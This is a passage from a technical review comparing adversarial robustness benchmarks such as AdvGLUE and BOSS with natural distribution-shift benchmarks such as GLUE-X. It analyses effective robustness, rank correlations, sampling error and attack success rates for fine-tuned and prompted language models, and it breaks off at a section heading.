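$$\text{effective robustness}(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f))$$

β is the prediction from the line, converted back to an accuracy. The logit scale stretches the two ends of the accuracy range. Going from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, while going from 50% to 51% barely changes them, and the logit scale counts the first as a much bigger step. It also keeps the line from predicting accuracies above 100%.

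Taori and colleagues give an example of two models. One falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. If the fitted line subtracted 1 from the logit of standard accuracy (an invented figure), it would predict shifted accuracies of 59.5% and 76.8%. The first model's effective robustness (actual minus predicted accuracy) would then be +15.5 points and the second's -0.8 points, even though the second is slightly more accurate on the shifted data.

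A training method could raise effective robustness by lowering shifted accuracy slightly less than standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the modified model's shifted accuracy minus the original model's. They consider a method useful only if both effective and relative robustness are positive.

One can compare the two kinds of robustness by fitting one line for the adversarial suite and another for the natural-shift suite, then correlating the models' distances from the two lines. If both are least-squares lines fitted to the same models on the same scales, this correlation is the partial correlation. Taori and colleagues made a similar comparison for image models and found almost no relationship (r = -0.05) between the accuracy models lost under attack and their effective robustness on a new set of photographs.

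Choosing different baseline models would change every model's effective robustness score. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) applies the method to language and fits the baseline to fully fine-tuned models, so those models have an average effective robustness of about zero by construction.

### When the line holds

Effective robustness makes sense only if ordinary models follow a line. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested this on more than 3,000 image models, using a scale very similar to the logit. It measured fit with R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, which equals the square of Pearson's r.

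| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten classes) | new photos collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet (photos in 1,000 classes) | new photos collected in a similar way | 0.996 |
| satellite images | later years, worst-performing region | 0.984 |
| wildlife cameras | other cameras | 0.881 for pretrained models, 0.536 for others |
| CIFAR-10 | the same photos with random noise | 0.44 |

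Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and accuracy on its replica followed the same linear relationship for old and new model designs, for different amounts of training data and throughout training. The relationship did not hold on Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides whose shifted data come from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on that hospital's slides.

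Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simplified mathematical setting in which each class is a cloud of points in a space with very many dimensions, and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction. A random direction in such a space is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one a given classifier uses to separate the classes. The shift therefore doesn't particularly harm any one model, and shifted accuracy follows in-distribution accuracy. If an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction instead, the relationship can be highly non-linear. A good linear fit for GLUE-X is therefore no reason to expect one for AdvGLUE or ANLI.

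The image test ImageNet-A contains photos that the model ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower standard accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while above that level each extra point of standard accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. They had to fit two lines that meet at ResNet-50. A single line would have made models near the bend appear unusually fragile and the best models unusually robust, only because the line fit the data poorly.

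The evidence for a linear relationship in text is more mixed. Yang and colleagues report one in most of GLUE-X's classification tasks. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes straight lines, lines with a bend, and V shapes in work with suites such as BOSS. In a V shape, a model's performance on shifted data first falls as its performance on the training distribution improves, then recovers.

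A line fitted to fine-tuned models may not apply to prompted models. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, ImageNet models tested on CIFAR-10 without training on it followed a different line and lost less accuracy under shift than models trained on it.

### When the line fails or reverses

Higher in-distribution accuracy can go with lower shifted accuracy when a model learns a shortcut that works on the training source but fails elsewhere. For example, a model that relies more on word overlap, the shortcut HANS tests for, could score higher on MNLI and lower on HANS.

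Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found reversals of this kind on Camelyon17 and, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets. They also found an inverse pattern in published results on three natural language inference benchmarks. Question-answering results from the same research group, where the shift was milder, showed the usual positive correlation. Teney and colleagues suspect that researchers often miss reversals by keeping only the version of each model with the best in-distribution score, which discards versions that score lower but are more robust.

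An average over a whole test set can also hide a reversal in part of it. Salaudeen and colleagues trained 710 language models, from BERT to GPT-2, to recognise toxic comments in CivilComments. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have higher accuracy on the full shifted test set. But on a subset of about 25,000 of its 52,823 comments, the correlation was -0.3 or lower. The researchers had searched for such a subset, which would normally make the finding suspect, so they measured the correlation on models not used in the search.

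For the comments that models most often got wrong, the correlation was close to zero. An adversarial suite made up of the hardest items might therefore correlate weakly with in-distribution accuracy simply because those items are hard. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

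### Across models and within one model

A correlation across different models can have the opposite sign from the correlation across versions of one model. Suppose a developer gives three models extra training on misspelled reviews:

| Model | Adversarial accuracy, before → after | Natural-shift accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 → 40 | 66 → 63 |
| Medium | 45 → 55 | 76 → 73 |
| Large | 60 → 70 | 86 → 83 |

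Across the three original models, r is 1. The training raised each model's adversarial accuracy by ten points and lowered its natural-shift accuracy by three. If the developer plotted all six versions together, r would still be 0.84, and the drop in natural-shift accuracy would be easy to miss.

Teney and colleagues found a real example, using in-distribution accuracy instead of the adversarial score. They took ten copies of an image model, pretrained with different random seeds, and retrained the last layer of each on Camelyon17 for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every copy, the versions with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on the new hospital's slides. But the copies also differed in overall performance. The downward trends disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted all ten copies together, using only the versions trained for ten passes.

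### How the choice of score changes the order

The same answers can produce opposite rankings. These three invented models take an adversarial test made by altering the reviews in the in-distribution test:

| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Drop on the adversarial test | Natural-shift accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 57 | 40% | 85 |
| Q | 80 | 52 | 35% | 72 |
| R | 70 | 49 | 30% | 65 |

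P ranks best and R worst by adversarial accuracy, but percentage drop reverses the ranking. The attack success rate over items the model first got right gives the same order as the drop, and equals it if no alteration turns a wrong answer into a right one. Spearman's rho between adversarial accuracy and natural-shift accuracy is 1, but it becomes -1 if adversarial accuracy is replaced with attack success rate, with the scale reversed so that a lower rate counts as better.

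Using the percentage drop for both tests would bring rho back to 1 here, since the natural-shift drops are 10.5%, 10% and 7.1%. But both drops are calculated from the same in-distribution score. If a model's score is too high by luck, both its drops will look too large, which alone creates some positive correlation. It is safer to correlate the two accuracies and control for in-distribution accuracy separately.

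### Sampling error

A test score is an estimate from a limited number of examples. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p is the accuracy and n is now the number of test examples. At 60% accuracy, the 148 sentiment items in AdvGLUE's development set give a standard error of about 4 points. The 78 paraphrase items in the same set give about 5.5. A 95% interval is roughly two standard errors either way, so a score of 60% on the sentiment items is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 52% to 68%.

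Comparing two models on the same items is more precise than comparing them on different items, because only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap between their scores. But if two models with similar scores differ on 30 of the 148 items, the standard error of the gap is still about 3.7 points.

Measurement noise pulls a correlation towards zero. For example, if the true adversarial accuracies of a group of models have a standard deviation of 6 points and each measurement has a standard error of 4 points, a true correlation of 1 with exactly measured natural-shift scores would appear as about 0.83.

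The number of models is often the tighter limit. Four models can appear in 24 different orders, so two unrelated tests would still rank them identically with a probability of 1/24, or about 4%. This figure is one-sided, meaning it doesn't count perfect disagreement. A researcher who checked five unrelated tasks would have about a 19% chance of finding perfect agreement on at least one.

The Fisher interval, which Salaudeen and colleagues use, gives a range for Pearson's r. It converts r to another scale, where the standard error is 1/√(n - 3) for n models, and converts the limits back. For an observed correlation of 0.8:

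| Number of models | 95% interval for r |
|---|---|
| 4 | -0.70 to 0.996 |
| 6 | -0.03 to 0.98 |
| 19 | 0.54 to 0.92 |

The intervals assume that the models are independent draws from a wider population. BERT-base and BERT-large are hardly independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. Salaudeen and colleagues kept adding models until adding another changed the correlation by less than 1%, which took 610 models for Camelyon17. Studies of AdvGLUE and GLUE-X have used a few dozen models at most.

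### Scores near chance or near the ceiling

A low correlation between two tests may be noise if every model scores near chance on one of them, as on some of Phang and colleagues' filtered test sets. The same is true if one test is too easy. If all the models score between 97% and 99% on a test of 148 items, they differ by only three or four answers.

The logit scale makes this worse near 100% accuracy, because it magnifies errors along with real differences. On 148 items, one more correct answer moves the logit about 15 times as far at 98% accuracy as at 60%. One or two reviews can therefore change the slope of a line fitted to such scores.

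A narrow range of in-distribution scores can hide a correlation. Teney and colleagues criticise an image benchmark whose developers tuned every method for in-distribution accuracy, reached 98% to 99% with all of them, and reported no correlation with shifted accuracy. With in-distribution accuracy varying so little, they were unlikely to find one.

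## What rankings of fine-tuned models show

The main results tables for AdvGLUE (2021) and GLUE-X (2022) have four fine-tuned models in common. Wang and colleagues published the adversarial scores and Yang and colleagues the natural-shift ones. Neither paper correlates the two suites, but the published averages are enough to do it:

| Model | AdvGLUE average | Rank | GLUE-X average | Rank | d | d² |
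|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 56.82 | 1 | 72.81 | 2 | -1 | 1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 50.21 | 2 | 71.62 | 3 | -1 | 1 |
| ELECTRA-large | 41.69 | 3 | 74.62 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| BERT-large | 33.68 | 4 | 65.80 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{4 \times (16-1)} = 1 - \frac{36}{60} = 0.4$$

Of the 24 possible orders of four models, 9 would give a rho of 0.4 or higher, so two unrelated tests would agree at least this well 37.5% of the time. Ranking the models by how much they drop from their ordinary GLUE score gives the same two orders, and so the same rho. Pearson's r is 0.62, with a 95% interval from -0.85 to 0.99.

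The result depends heavily on which models are in the sample:

| Model left out | rho for the other three |
|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | 1.0 |
| T5-large | 0.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.5 |
| BERT-large | -0.5 |

BERT-large, the oldest of the four models, is last on both suites, and the correlation is negative without it. The two rankings disagree only because of ELECTRA-large, which has the best GLUE-X average of the 19 models Yang and colleagues ranked but scores 15 points below T5-large on AdvGLUE. Sampling error can't explain that gap, since the standard error of an AdvGLUE average is about one point.

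Correcting for the surrogate penalty wouldn't improve the agreement between the rankings of these four models. Without the penalty, RoBERTa-large might rank above T5-large, and rho would fall to 0.2. If the penalty lowered BERT-large's score by more than eight points, removing it would put BERT-large above ELECTRA, and rho would fall to -0.2.

### Ordinary GLUE as a predictor

Ordinary GLUE scores predict the GLUE-X order of these four models better than AdvGLUE scores do. The two papers report different GLUE averages but rank the models in the same order: ELECTRA, RoBERTa, T5, BERT. This order has a rho of 0.8 with the GLUE-X order and 0.2 with the AdvGLUE order.

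The sample for GLUE and GLUE-X is much larger. Across all 19 models in Yang and colleagues' table, rho between the two is 0.95. T5-small's rank changes the most, from 17th on GLUE to 12th on GLUE-X. A model's ordinary GLUE average therefore roughly predicts its rank under natural shift, so an adversarial score can add little to that prediction.

This holds on average, but Yang and colleagues found an inverse relationship for one task, MRPC, the smaller of the two paraphrase tasks. T5-small scored 71.63 on MRPC's shifted tests, the second-best of all 19 models and ahead of ELECTRA-large at 69.96. Yang and colleagues suggest that the limited number of test samples may be responsible.

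AdvGLUE's table has two more models without special robustness training, DeBERTa-large and ALBERT-xxlarge. Across all six, the rho between GLUE and AdvGLUE is only 0.37, but it rises to 0.9 without ELECTRA-large. For the other five models, ordinary accuracy predicts adversarial accuracy almost as well as it predicts natural-shift accuracy in the larger sample. Six models are too few to tell whether ELECTRA-large is an exception or one of many such models.

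### The correlation task by task

Five tasks appear in both suites. For each, the table lists the four models from best to worst:

| Task | Order on AdvGLUE | Order on GLUE-X | rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | T5, ELECTRA, RoBERTa, BERT | T5, ELECTRA, RoBERTa, BERT | 1.0 |
| SST-2 | T5, ELECTRA, RoBERTa, BERT | ELECTRA, T5, RoBERTa, BERT | 0.8 |
| MNLI (matched) | RoBERTa, T5, BERT, ELECTRA | RoBERTa, ELECTRA, T5, BERT | 0.4 |
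| RTE | T5, RoBERTa, BERT, ELECTRA | T5, ELECTRA, RoBERTa, BERT | 0.4 |
| QQP | T5, ELECTRA, RoBERTa, BERT | ELECTRA, RoBERTa, T5, BERT | 0.4 |

"Matched" means the original MNLI examples came from the same genres as the training data. AdvGLUE also has a mismatched part, with examples from other genres, and the models rank in the same order on it.

The two highest correlations depend on very small differences in score. On adversarial sentiment, ELECTRA scores 58.59% and RoBERTa 58.52%, a difference of one sentence out of 1,420. Two more correct answers from RoBERTa would have put it ahead and lowered rho from 0.8 to 0.4. On adversarial QNLI, T5 leads ELECTRA by one item out of 968, and two more correct answers from ELECTRA would have lowered rho from 1 to 0.8. With five tasks, one perfect correlation could also easily occur by chance.

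All five correlations are positive, but they aren't independent, because they come from the same four models and BERT-large ranks last of the four on every GLUE-X task. It also ranks last on three of the AdvGLUE tasks and third on the other two.

The GLUE-X averages cover eight tasks, while AdvGLUE covers five. Averaging only the five shared tasks leaves the GLUE-X order unchanged but shrinks the gaps:

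| Model | GLUE-X, five shared tasks | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | 81.6 | 41.7 |
| T5-large | 81.1 | 56.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.8 | 50.2 |
| BERT-large | 75.6 | 33.7 |

Most of ELECTRA's lead over T5 in the full average comes from CoLA, the grammar task, which AdvGLUE leaves out. On the shared tasks, the top three models are within 0.8 points of one another, but on AdvGLUE they are spread across 15 points. A rank correlation ignores the size of these gaps. The three models are more accurately described as about equally good under natural shift and very unequal under attack, so their natural-shift scores would not have helped anyone choose the one most robust to attack.

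### ELECTRA-large on adversarial inference

ELECTRA-large ranks highly under natural shift on MNLI and RTE, the two tasks that pull down its AdvGLUE average. It scores 76.94% on MNLI's shifted tests, third of the 19 models, but 14.62% on the matched part of adversarial MNLI. On RTE it scores 78.74% under natural shift, second of the 19, but 23.03% under attack. Both adversarial scores are far below chance, and each is the lowest on its task among the ten models in Wang and colleagues' table, including BERT-large.

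If the altered text only made a model's answers random, the model would score close to chance. ELECTRA scores well below chance, with 23% on RTE, where chance is about 50%, so the alterations must push it towards a particular wrong answer.

If ELECTRA had guessed at random on these two tasks and kept its other scores, its AdvGLUE average would have been about 50.3, just above RoBERTa's 50.2. It would then have ranked second, and this change in one model's scores on two tasks would have raised the correlation between the suites from a weak 0.4 to a strong 0.8.

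That behaviour still matters to anyone who plans to use ELECTRA. A developer who picked the best model on GLUE-X for an inference task would have picked one of the strongest under natural shift but the worst under attack. This one case shows that a high natural-shift score doesn't guarantee even average adversarial robustness, though not how common such cases are.

### The correlation by type of attack

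AdvGLUE also comes with a diagnostic table that breaks the scores down by attack. The last column gives each slice's rank correlation with the GLUE-X average:

| Type of example | T5 | RoBERTa | ELECTRA | BERT | rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms (TextFooler) | 60.04 | 56.54 | 43.07 | 42.02 | 0.4 |
| Typos (TextBugger) | 67.94 | 57.19 | 45.12 | 31.96 | 0.4 |
| Words predicted by BERT (BERT-ATTACK) | 64.60 | 60.47 | 47.95 | 45.18 | 0.4 |
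| Words from HowNet (SememePSO) | 59.84 | 49.81 | 46.33 | 45.86 | 0.4 |
| Combined word changes (CompAttack) | 58.50 | 55.92 | 47.33 | 33.85 | 0.4 |
| Changed grammar | 50.54 | 50.49 | 43.47 | 44.86 | -0.2 |
| Irrelevant text added | 42.20 | 41.89 | 33.30 | 24.16 | 0.4 |
| CheckList templates | 69.02 | 37.78 | 32.20 | 16.33 | 0.4 |
| StressTest number problems | 23.20 | 28.35 | 26.29 | 23.20 | 0.2 |
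| ANLI | 17.10 | 16.58 | 26.94 | 13.47 | 1.0 |
| AdvSQuAD | 52.63 | 35.09 | 52.63 | 10.53 | 0.95 |

The models rank in the same order under all five word-level attacks as they do on the full AdvGLUE average. Their scores differ most under typos, where T5 scores more than twice as high as BERT. ELECTRA ranks third under each of these attacks, although it has the best GLUE-X average. The two subsets that agree best with GLUE-X, ANLI and AdvSQuAD, both come from outside GLUE. ANLI's hypotheses are new text, and AdvSQuAD's passages contain an added sentence designed to distract the model.

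One could conclude that adversarial examples agree with natural-shift tests when they consist of new text and disagree when a program has altered old text. The idea is plausible, because new text from a different source involves some natural shift as well. But the evidence for it here is thin:

- All four models score below the 33% expected from guessing on the ANLI slice, which has only 193 items. T5 answered 33 correctly and RoBERTa 32.
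- The GLUE-X average covers eight tasks, while ANLI is an inference dataset. Against GLUE-X's own tests for MNLI, the ANLI slice's rho is 0.4, the same as for typos.
- AdvSQuAD has 57 items, and T5 and ELECTRA tie on it.
- With eleven slices to look through, the chance of at least one perfect match would be about 37% even if every slice were unrelated to GLUE-X. (This treats the slices as independent, which they aren't.)

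The slices help locate ELECTRA's weakness. It ranks last of the four models on MNLI as a whole, but first on ANLI and second on the number problems, which are both slices of MNLI. Subtracting the 387 items in those two slices leaves it with an accuracy somewhere between 11% and 19% on the other MNLI items, which attack programs altered or padded with irrelevant text. Relative to the other models, it does well on inference problems that people wrote to be difficult.

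### How far four models can be trusted

GLUE-X shows how misleading a comparison of only four models can be. Its MNLI and QNLI tests both measure natural shift, so they should rank models fairly similarly. The rho between them is 0.76 across all 19 models but 0.2 across the four models above, which is lower than the 0.4 between AdvGLUE and GLUE-X.

The four are a poor sample partly because they are all large, with 334 to 738 million parameters. Three of them do about equally well on most GLUE-X tasks. The full set includes much weaker models, such as DistilBERT and the smallest GPT-2, which rank low on both tests and so raise the correlation. If Wang and colleagues had also tested weak models on AdvGLUE, its correlation with GLUE-X might have been much higher too. But a buyer choosing between several good models needs to know whether their order is the same on both tests, and a large sample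 with many weak models can show a high correlation even when it isn't.

Separate teams also fine-tuned the models in the two tables, each with its own settings, so "RoBERTa-large" in one table is a different copy from "RoBERTa-large" in the other. A model's vulnerability to AdvGLUE's attacks depends partly on its random seed, as the new copies of the surrogates showed, so some of the disagreement between the two suites could come from differences between copies.

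A better study would run many models through both kinds of test after training each one only once. For natural shift in question answering, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* comes close to this. It covers more than 350 models with different designs, pretraining data and methods of adaptation. All of them except the zero-shot ones, which get no examples, learned the task from the training set of SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Every model then faced 15 other question-answering datasets. SQuAD makes a convenient reference point because human performance on it is well known, at an F1 score of around 95. (F1 gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one.)

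The study counts a model as robust if its performance stays consistent from SQuAD to the other datasets. This is closer to measuring the drop in performance than accuracy on the shifted data.

### Adversarial and natural sets within one task

BOSS allows a more direct comparison because it has adversarial and natural test sets for the same task, and each model takes all of them after the same training. Yuan and colleagues published scores for two conventionally fine-tuned T5 models of different sizes:

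| Test set | How people made it | Smaller T5 | T5-3B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | written to fool models | 51.19 | 57.48 | +6.29 |
| NewsQA | questions on news articles | 63.77 | 66.40 | +2.63 |
| SearchQA | quiz questions with search results | 37.47 | 34.75 | -2.72 |
| ANLI | written to fool models | 36.19 | 45.97 | +9.78 |
| ContractNLI | statements about contracts | 37.06 | 44.57 | +7.51 |
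| WANLI | generated by a language model | 63.32 | 65.16 | +1.84 |

(Yuan and colleagues call the smaller model T5-base in one place, but its scores match those they give elsewhere for T5-large.)

The larger model does better on both adversarial sets and on three of the other four. Within each task, its biggest gain is on the adversarial set. The two models are only 1.24 points apart on the original test sets, SQuAD and MNLI, so the difference between them on the adversarial sets is barely visible in ordinary accuracy. But the AdversarialQA ranking is reversed on SearchQA, where the smaller model does better.

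Two models can't give a meaningful correlation. The same results table has four other models, which Yuan and colleagues prompted without further training on the task: T0-3B, LLaMA-7B, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo. Adding their zero-shot scores gives six models and these rank correlations:

| Pair of test sets | rho |
|---|---|
| AdversarialQA and NewsQA | 0.89 |
| AdversarialQA and SearchQA | -0.37 |
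| NewsQA and SearchQA | -0.71 |
| ANLI and WANLI | 0.49 |
| ANLI and ContractNLI | -0.43 |
| WANLI and ContractNLI | -0.66 |

Model rankings on NewsQA and SearchQA, the two natural sets for question answering, differ more from each other than either does from the ranking on AdversarialQA. The two fine-tuned models are the best on NewsQA and the worst on SearchQA. GPT-3.5-turbo is first on SearchQA and fifth on NewsQA, perhaps because it had already learned the answers to many quiz questions in training. The rankings here seem to depend less on whether a test set is adversarial than on whether it tests general knowledge or skills learned from SQuAD.

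AdversarialQA and NewsQA have a rank correlation of 0.89. Only 12 of the 720 possible orders of six models would match as well or better, a chance of 1.7% before allowing for the six pairs in the table. But each set also has a rho of 0.94 with SQuAD. If both followed SQuAD and had nothing else in common, their expected correlation would be 0.94 times 0.94, or about 0.89. With SQuAD held constant, their partial rank correlation is -0.03. For these six models, then, the AdversarialQA ranking doesn't help predict the NewsQA ranking once the SQuAD ranking is known.

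T0-3B and an untuned T5-3B both score exactly 46.29% on ContractNLI, which suggests that each model repeated a single answer for every item. The smaller fine-tuned T5 scores nine points lower. A ranking in which a constant answer beats a trained model doesn't measure much about inference, so the two negative correlations with ContractNLI are probably of little value.

### Changes over the course of training

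Yuan and colleagues also studied how shifted accuracy changes as in-distribution accuracy improves. They produced models of varying quality from T5 and DeBERTa by changing four things: the size of the model, the number of training examples, the length of training and the number of parameters they allowed to change. For each test set they then plotted shifted accuracy against in-distribution accuracy. The plots fall into three types, with one exception:

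| Shape | Test sets |
|---|---|
| Rising straight line or lines | all sentiment and name-finding sets; Implicit Hate and ToxiGen for toxic comments |
| Rising line that becomes steeper at a bend | AdversarialQA, NewsQA, SearchQA |
| V shape, falling and then rising | ANLI, ContractNLI, WANLI |
| Falling lines | AdvCivil |

For both question answering and inference, accuracy on the adversarial set follows the same general pattern as accuracy on the task's other sets. As an inference model's in-distribution accuracy improves, its accuracy on ANLI, ContractNLI and WANLI falls and then rises. The fall is gentle and the rise steep on ANLI, while the reverse is true on ContractNLI and WANLI. Across versions of one model, adversarial and shifted accuracy would be positively correlated at most points in training simply because both depend on in-distribution accuracy in a similar way.

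For toxic comments, however, adversarial and natural-shift accuracy move in opposite directions. As models get better on Civil Comments, the training source, they get better on Implicit Hate and ToxiGen but worse on AdvCivil. AdvCivil is also the only one of these test sets that a program made by altering existing text. ANLI and AdversarialQA, which people wrote, don't show the reversal. This fits the pattern in AdvGLUE's slices, where ANLI matched GLUE-X better than typos did, though in both cases the difference is based on very few test sets.

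Scores elsewhere in the paper partly support the reversal. Yuan and colleagues give two different sets of figures for the smaller T5 on toxic comments, plus one for T5-3B:

| Run | Civil Comments | AdvCivil | Implicit Hate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B | 86.32 | 60.75 | 63.12 | 70.64 |
| Smaller T5, first set of figures | 87.15 | 57.47 | 63.77 | 68.83 |
| Smaller T5, second set of figures | 88.63 | 50.67 | 62.29 | 65.74 |

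AdvCivil accuracy falls as Civil Comments accuracy rises, as the plots suggest it should. ToxiGen accuracy also falls, although the plots suggest it should rise. The trend across a whole training process may therefore not apply to a choice between finished models that are within a few points of one another. Yuan and colleagues also removed outlying points by hand to make the fitted lines clearer, which makes the relationships look tidier than they were in the raw results.

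### Which tests strong models still fail

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, asked which robustness tests were still difficult for fine-tuned models. They collected the training and test sets used in 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and, after filtering, had 101 pairs of a training set and a test set. They fine-tuned 19 models from the RoBERTa, DeBERTa, OPT, GPT-2 and T5 families, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. Most results are averages over three random seeds, but they trained the largest models only once.

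They treated a natural-shift test as no longer informative if at least one model scored above 90% on the original test and lost no more than three points on the shifted one. Fourteen pairs of original and shifted tests met this standard, many of them involving sentiment. A T5 model with 11 billion parameters, trained on SST-2, scored 95.99% on held-out SST-2 sentences, 97.45% on Yelp reviews and 95.73% on Amazon reviews. Even the smallest GPT-2 lost less than a point between SST-2 and another set of film reviews.

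Gupta and colleagues then looked at challenge sets, which researchers build to be difficult for models. For each one they took the best score by any model with at least 85% in-distribution accuracy. Comparing these with the natural-shift results gives a different picture for each task:

| Task | Ordinary text from another source | Text built to be difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Yelp 97.5, Amazon 95.7 | edited IMDB reviews 94.5 and 95.7 |
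| Inference | SNLI to MNLI 88.9 | ANLI 66.0, 53.5 and 49.6 in its three rounds |
| Paraphrase | QQP to Twitter 85.6 | PAWS-QQP 50.9 |
| Reading comprehension | NewsQA 66.6, Natural Questions 66.5 | AddSent 84.1, adversarial paraphrases 85.9 |

In the edited IMDB reviews, people made small changes that also changed the correct answer. PAWS-QQP contains question pairs that share most of their words in scrambled order, and AddSent adds a misleading sentence to a passage. For sentiment, inference and paraphrase, the middle column shows the score of the model that held up best relative to its in-distribution accuracy, which is not always the highest score.

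In inference and paraphrase, the best models handled ordinary text from another source quite well but failed on difficult text. In reading comprehension, by contrast, the best model scored about 17 points higher on AddSent, a 2017 adversarial test, than on ordinary questions about news articles. Adversarial tests therefore aren't always harder, and passing one doesn't mean that a model will do well on text from a new source.

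Natural-shift results also vary within a task. Models trained on MNLI did well on SNLI, which consists of photo captions, but poorly on DNLI, which consists of sentences from dialogue. Gupta and colleagues point out that GLUE-X includes SNLI but not DNLI. Including DNLI would have lowered GLUE-X's averages for inference and might have changed how the models ranked.

Scores on HANS, the test of the word-overlap shortcut, vary even more. The best score was 98.9% on the part where the two sentences share their words, but about 70% on each of the other two parts. The training data matters too. A T5 model with 11 billion parameters that Gupta and colleagues trained on WANLI scored only 78.3% on held-out WANLI examples but did well on all three parts of HANS. When models are trained on different datasets, one with a lower in-distribution score can be more robust, which is a reason not to mix training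 sources in a correlation.

Using this study as evidence about correlation has two main problems. Gupta and colleagues report the best score on each test, and these scores may come from different models, so they don't show whether a model that did well on ANLI also did well on DNLI. The best scores also show what was possible rather than what a typical model achieved, so a test with a top score of 97% may still separate the other 18 models. The three-point limit and the 90% threshold are reasonable, but a slightly stricter or looser rule would have changed the number of solved tests.

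### When in-distribution scores stop separating models

In the same study, accuracy on QQP's own test set can't predict robustness because it hardly varies, with all 19 models scoring above 89%. Gupta and colleagues also gave the models 53 CheckList tests, which use simple templates to check specific abilities such as handling negation, synonyms or the order of events. The smallest OPT model had the lowest overall accuracy on these tests, at 51%. On seven of the tests, no model scored above 60%.

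Larger models generally did better on the CheckList tests, but the gains levelled off, and on some tests accuracy fell by 10 points or more from one size to the next. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters, LLaMA-2 and TüLU-2, did no better after fine-tuning than the largest T5. When models score this close on QQP, a developer needs a harder test to find the robust one. AdvGLUE's CheckList slice shows a similar spread, from 16% for BERT-large to 69% for T5-large, although it mixes three tasks.

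### Attack success rates and model rankings

AdvGLUE and BOSS give every model the same stored examples. Many studies instead attack each model separately and report the attack success rate. Gupta and colleagues argue that these rates greatly exaggerate how often attacks work. They ran five attack programs on their 19 models and counted an attack as successful only if it met three conditions:

1. The model's answer changed from right to wrong.
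2. The correct answer for the altered text was still the same as before.
3. A separate detector, trained to recognise altered text, failed to flag it.

TextFooler's success rate against GPT-2 XL on MNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%. This is the most favourable case, because Gupta and colleagues had trained the detector on TextFooler's output. But the success rate of DeepWordBug, which misspells words and was not used to train the detector, also fell on MNLI, by 51.5 points.

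Part of the fall is due to the second condition. For three of the five attacks, GPT-4, which served as judge, decided that about 40% of the altered MNLI examples had a new correct answer, and the share was higher for a fourth. Raw attack success rates count a model as fooled when it notices the change in meaning and gives the new correct answer, so they could rank it below a model that misses the change. They also do little to distinguish models if nearly every attack succeeds on nearly every model.

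The stricter rate depends on the detector's performance as well as the model's robustness, so a figure of 6% doesn't mean that GPT-2 XL itself resisted TextFooler. Gupta and colleagues also used only 100 examples per task, and they estimate that GPT-4's labels were wrong 10% to 20% of the time. One of them checked a sample by hand and found that 35% of TextFooler's MNLI examples were too garbled or ambiguous to label.

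AdvGLUE's curated examples are more reliable than raw attack rates for comparing the two kinds of robustness, but they introduce the surrogate penalty, which attacking each model separately would avoid. No comparison here combines separate attacks on each model, checked labels and natural-shift tests for the same large group of models. The newest models compared date from 2023, so the rankings show how an earlier generation behaved.

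## What comparisons of prompted large language models show

Prompted models need no task-specific training, so one team can run many of them on both kinds of test. But few people outside the developer know what text a model was trained on, so it is hard to say what counts as a shift.

### Natural shift when the training data are secret

In the ChatGPT study, Wang and colleagues ruled out GLUE-X because they suspected that ChatGPT's training data might include all of GLUE, though they did not test this.

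They instead used two newer datasets, which they call "out-of-example", meaning that the individual items should be new to the model even if the type of text is familiar. One has 205,053 Flipkart reviews, of which they kept the 331 that were 150 to 160 characters long. The other, DDXPlus, has records of about 1.3 million patients with their symptoms and diagnoses. They sampled 100 patients, translated the records from French and asked each model to pick the most probable disease.

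Neither dataset fully fits the definition of natural shift. DDXPlus's patients are synthetic, so the text is not ordinary writing from another source. The Flipkart dataset is from 2022, but shoppers could have posted some of the reviews on a public website before then. A model trained after the datasets were released, such as one whose training data run to 2025, may also have seen either of them in training.

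*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is a broad evaluation that centres on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its tests of distribution shift avoid existing datasets because nobody could check whether the models had been trained on them. Instead, they use SST-2 film reviews rewritten in rarer styles, such as that of the Bible, and questions about news from after the models' training. The rewritten reviews are probably unfamiliar to the models, but a program wrote them. The news questions use ordinary text, but they test knowledge of events the models could not have learned about.

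Worked examples in the prompt can also serve as a known reference source. In *DecodingTrust*, GPT-3.5 scored 63.1% on Bible-style reviews with no examples, 65.0% with eight ordinary film reviews as examples, and 71.3% with eight Bible-style ones. GPT-4's scores barely changed, at 83.1%, 83.2% and 84.6%. Researchers can measure the shift between the examples and the test text, but the effect of pretraining remains unknown.

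### Ten models in early 2023

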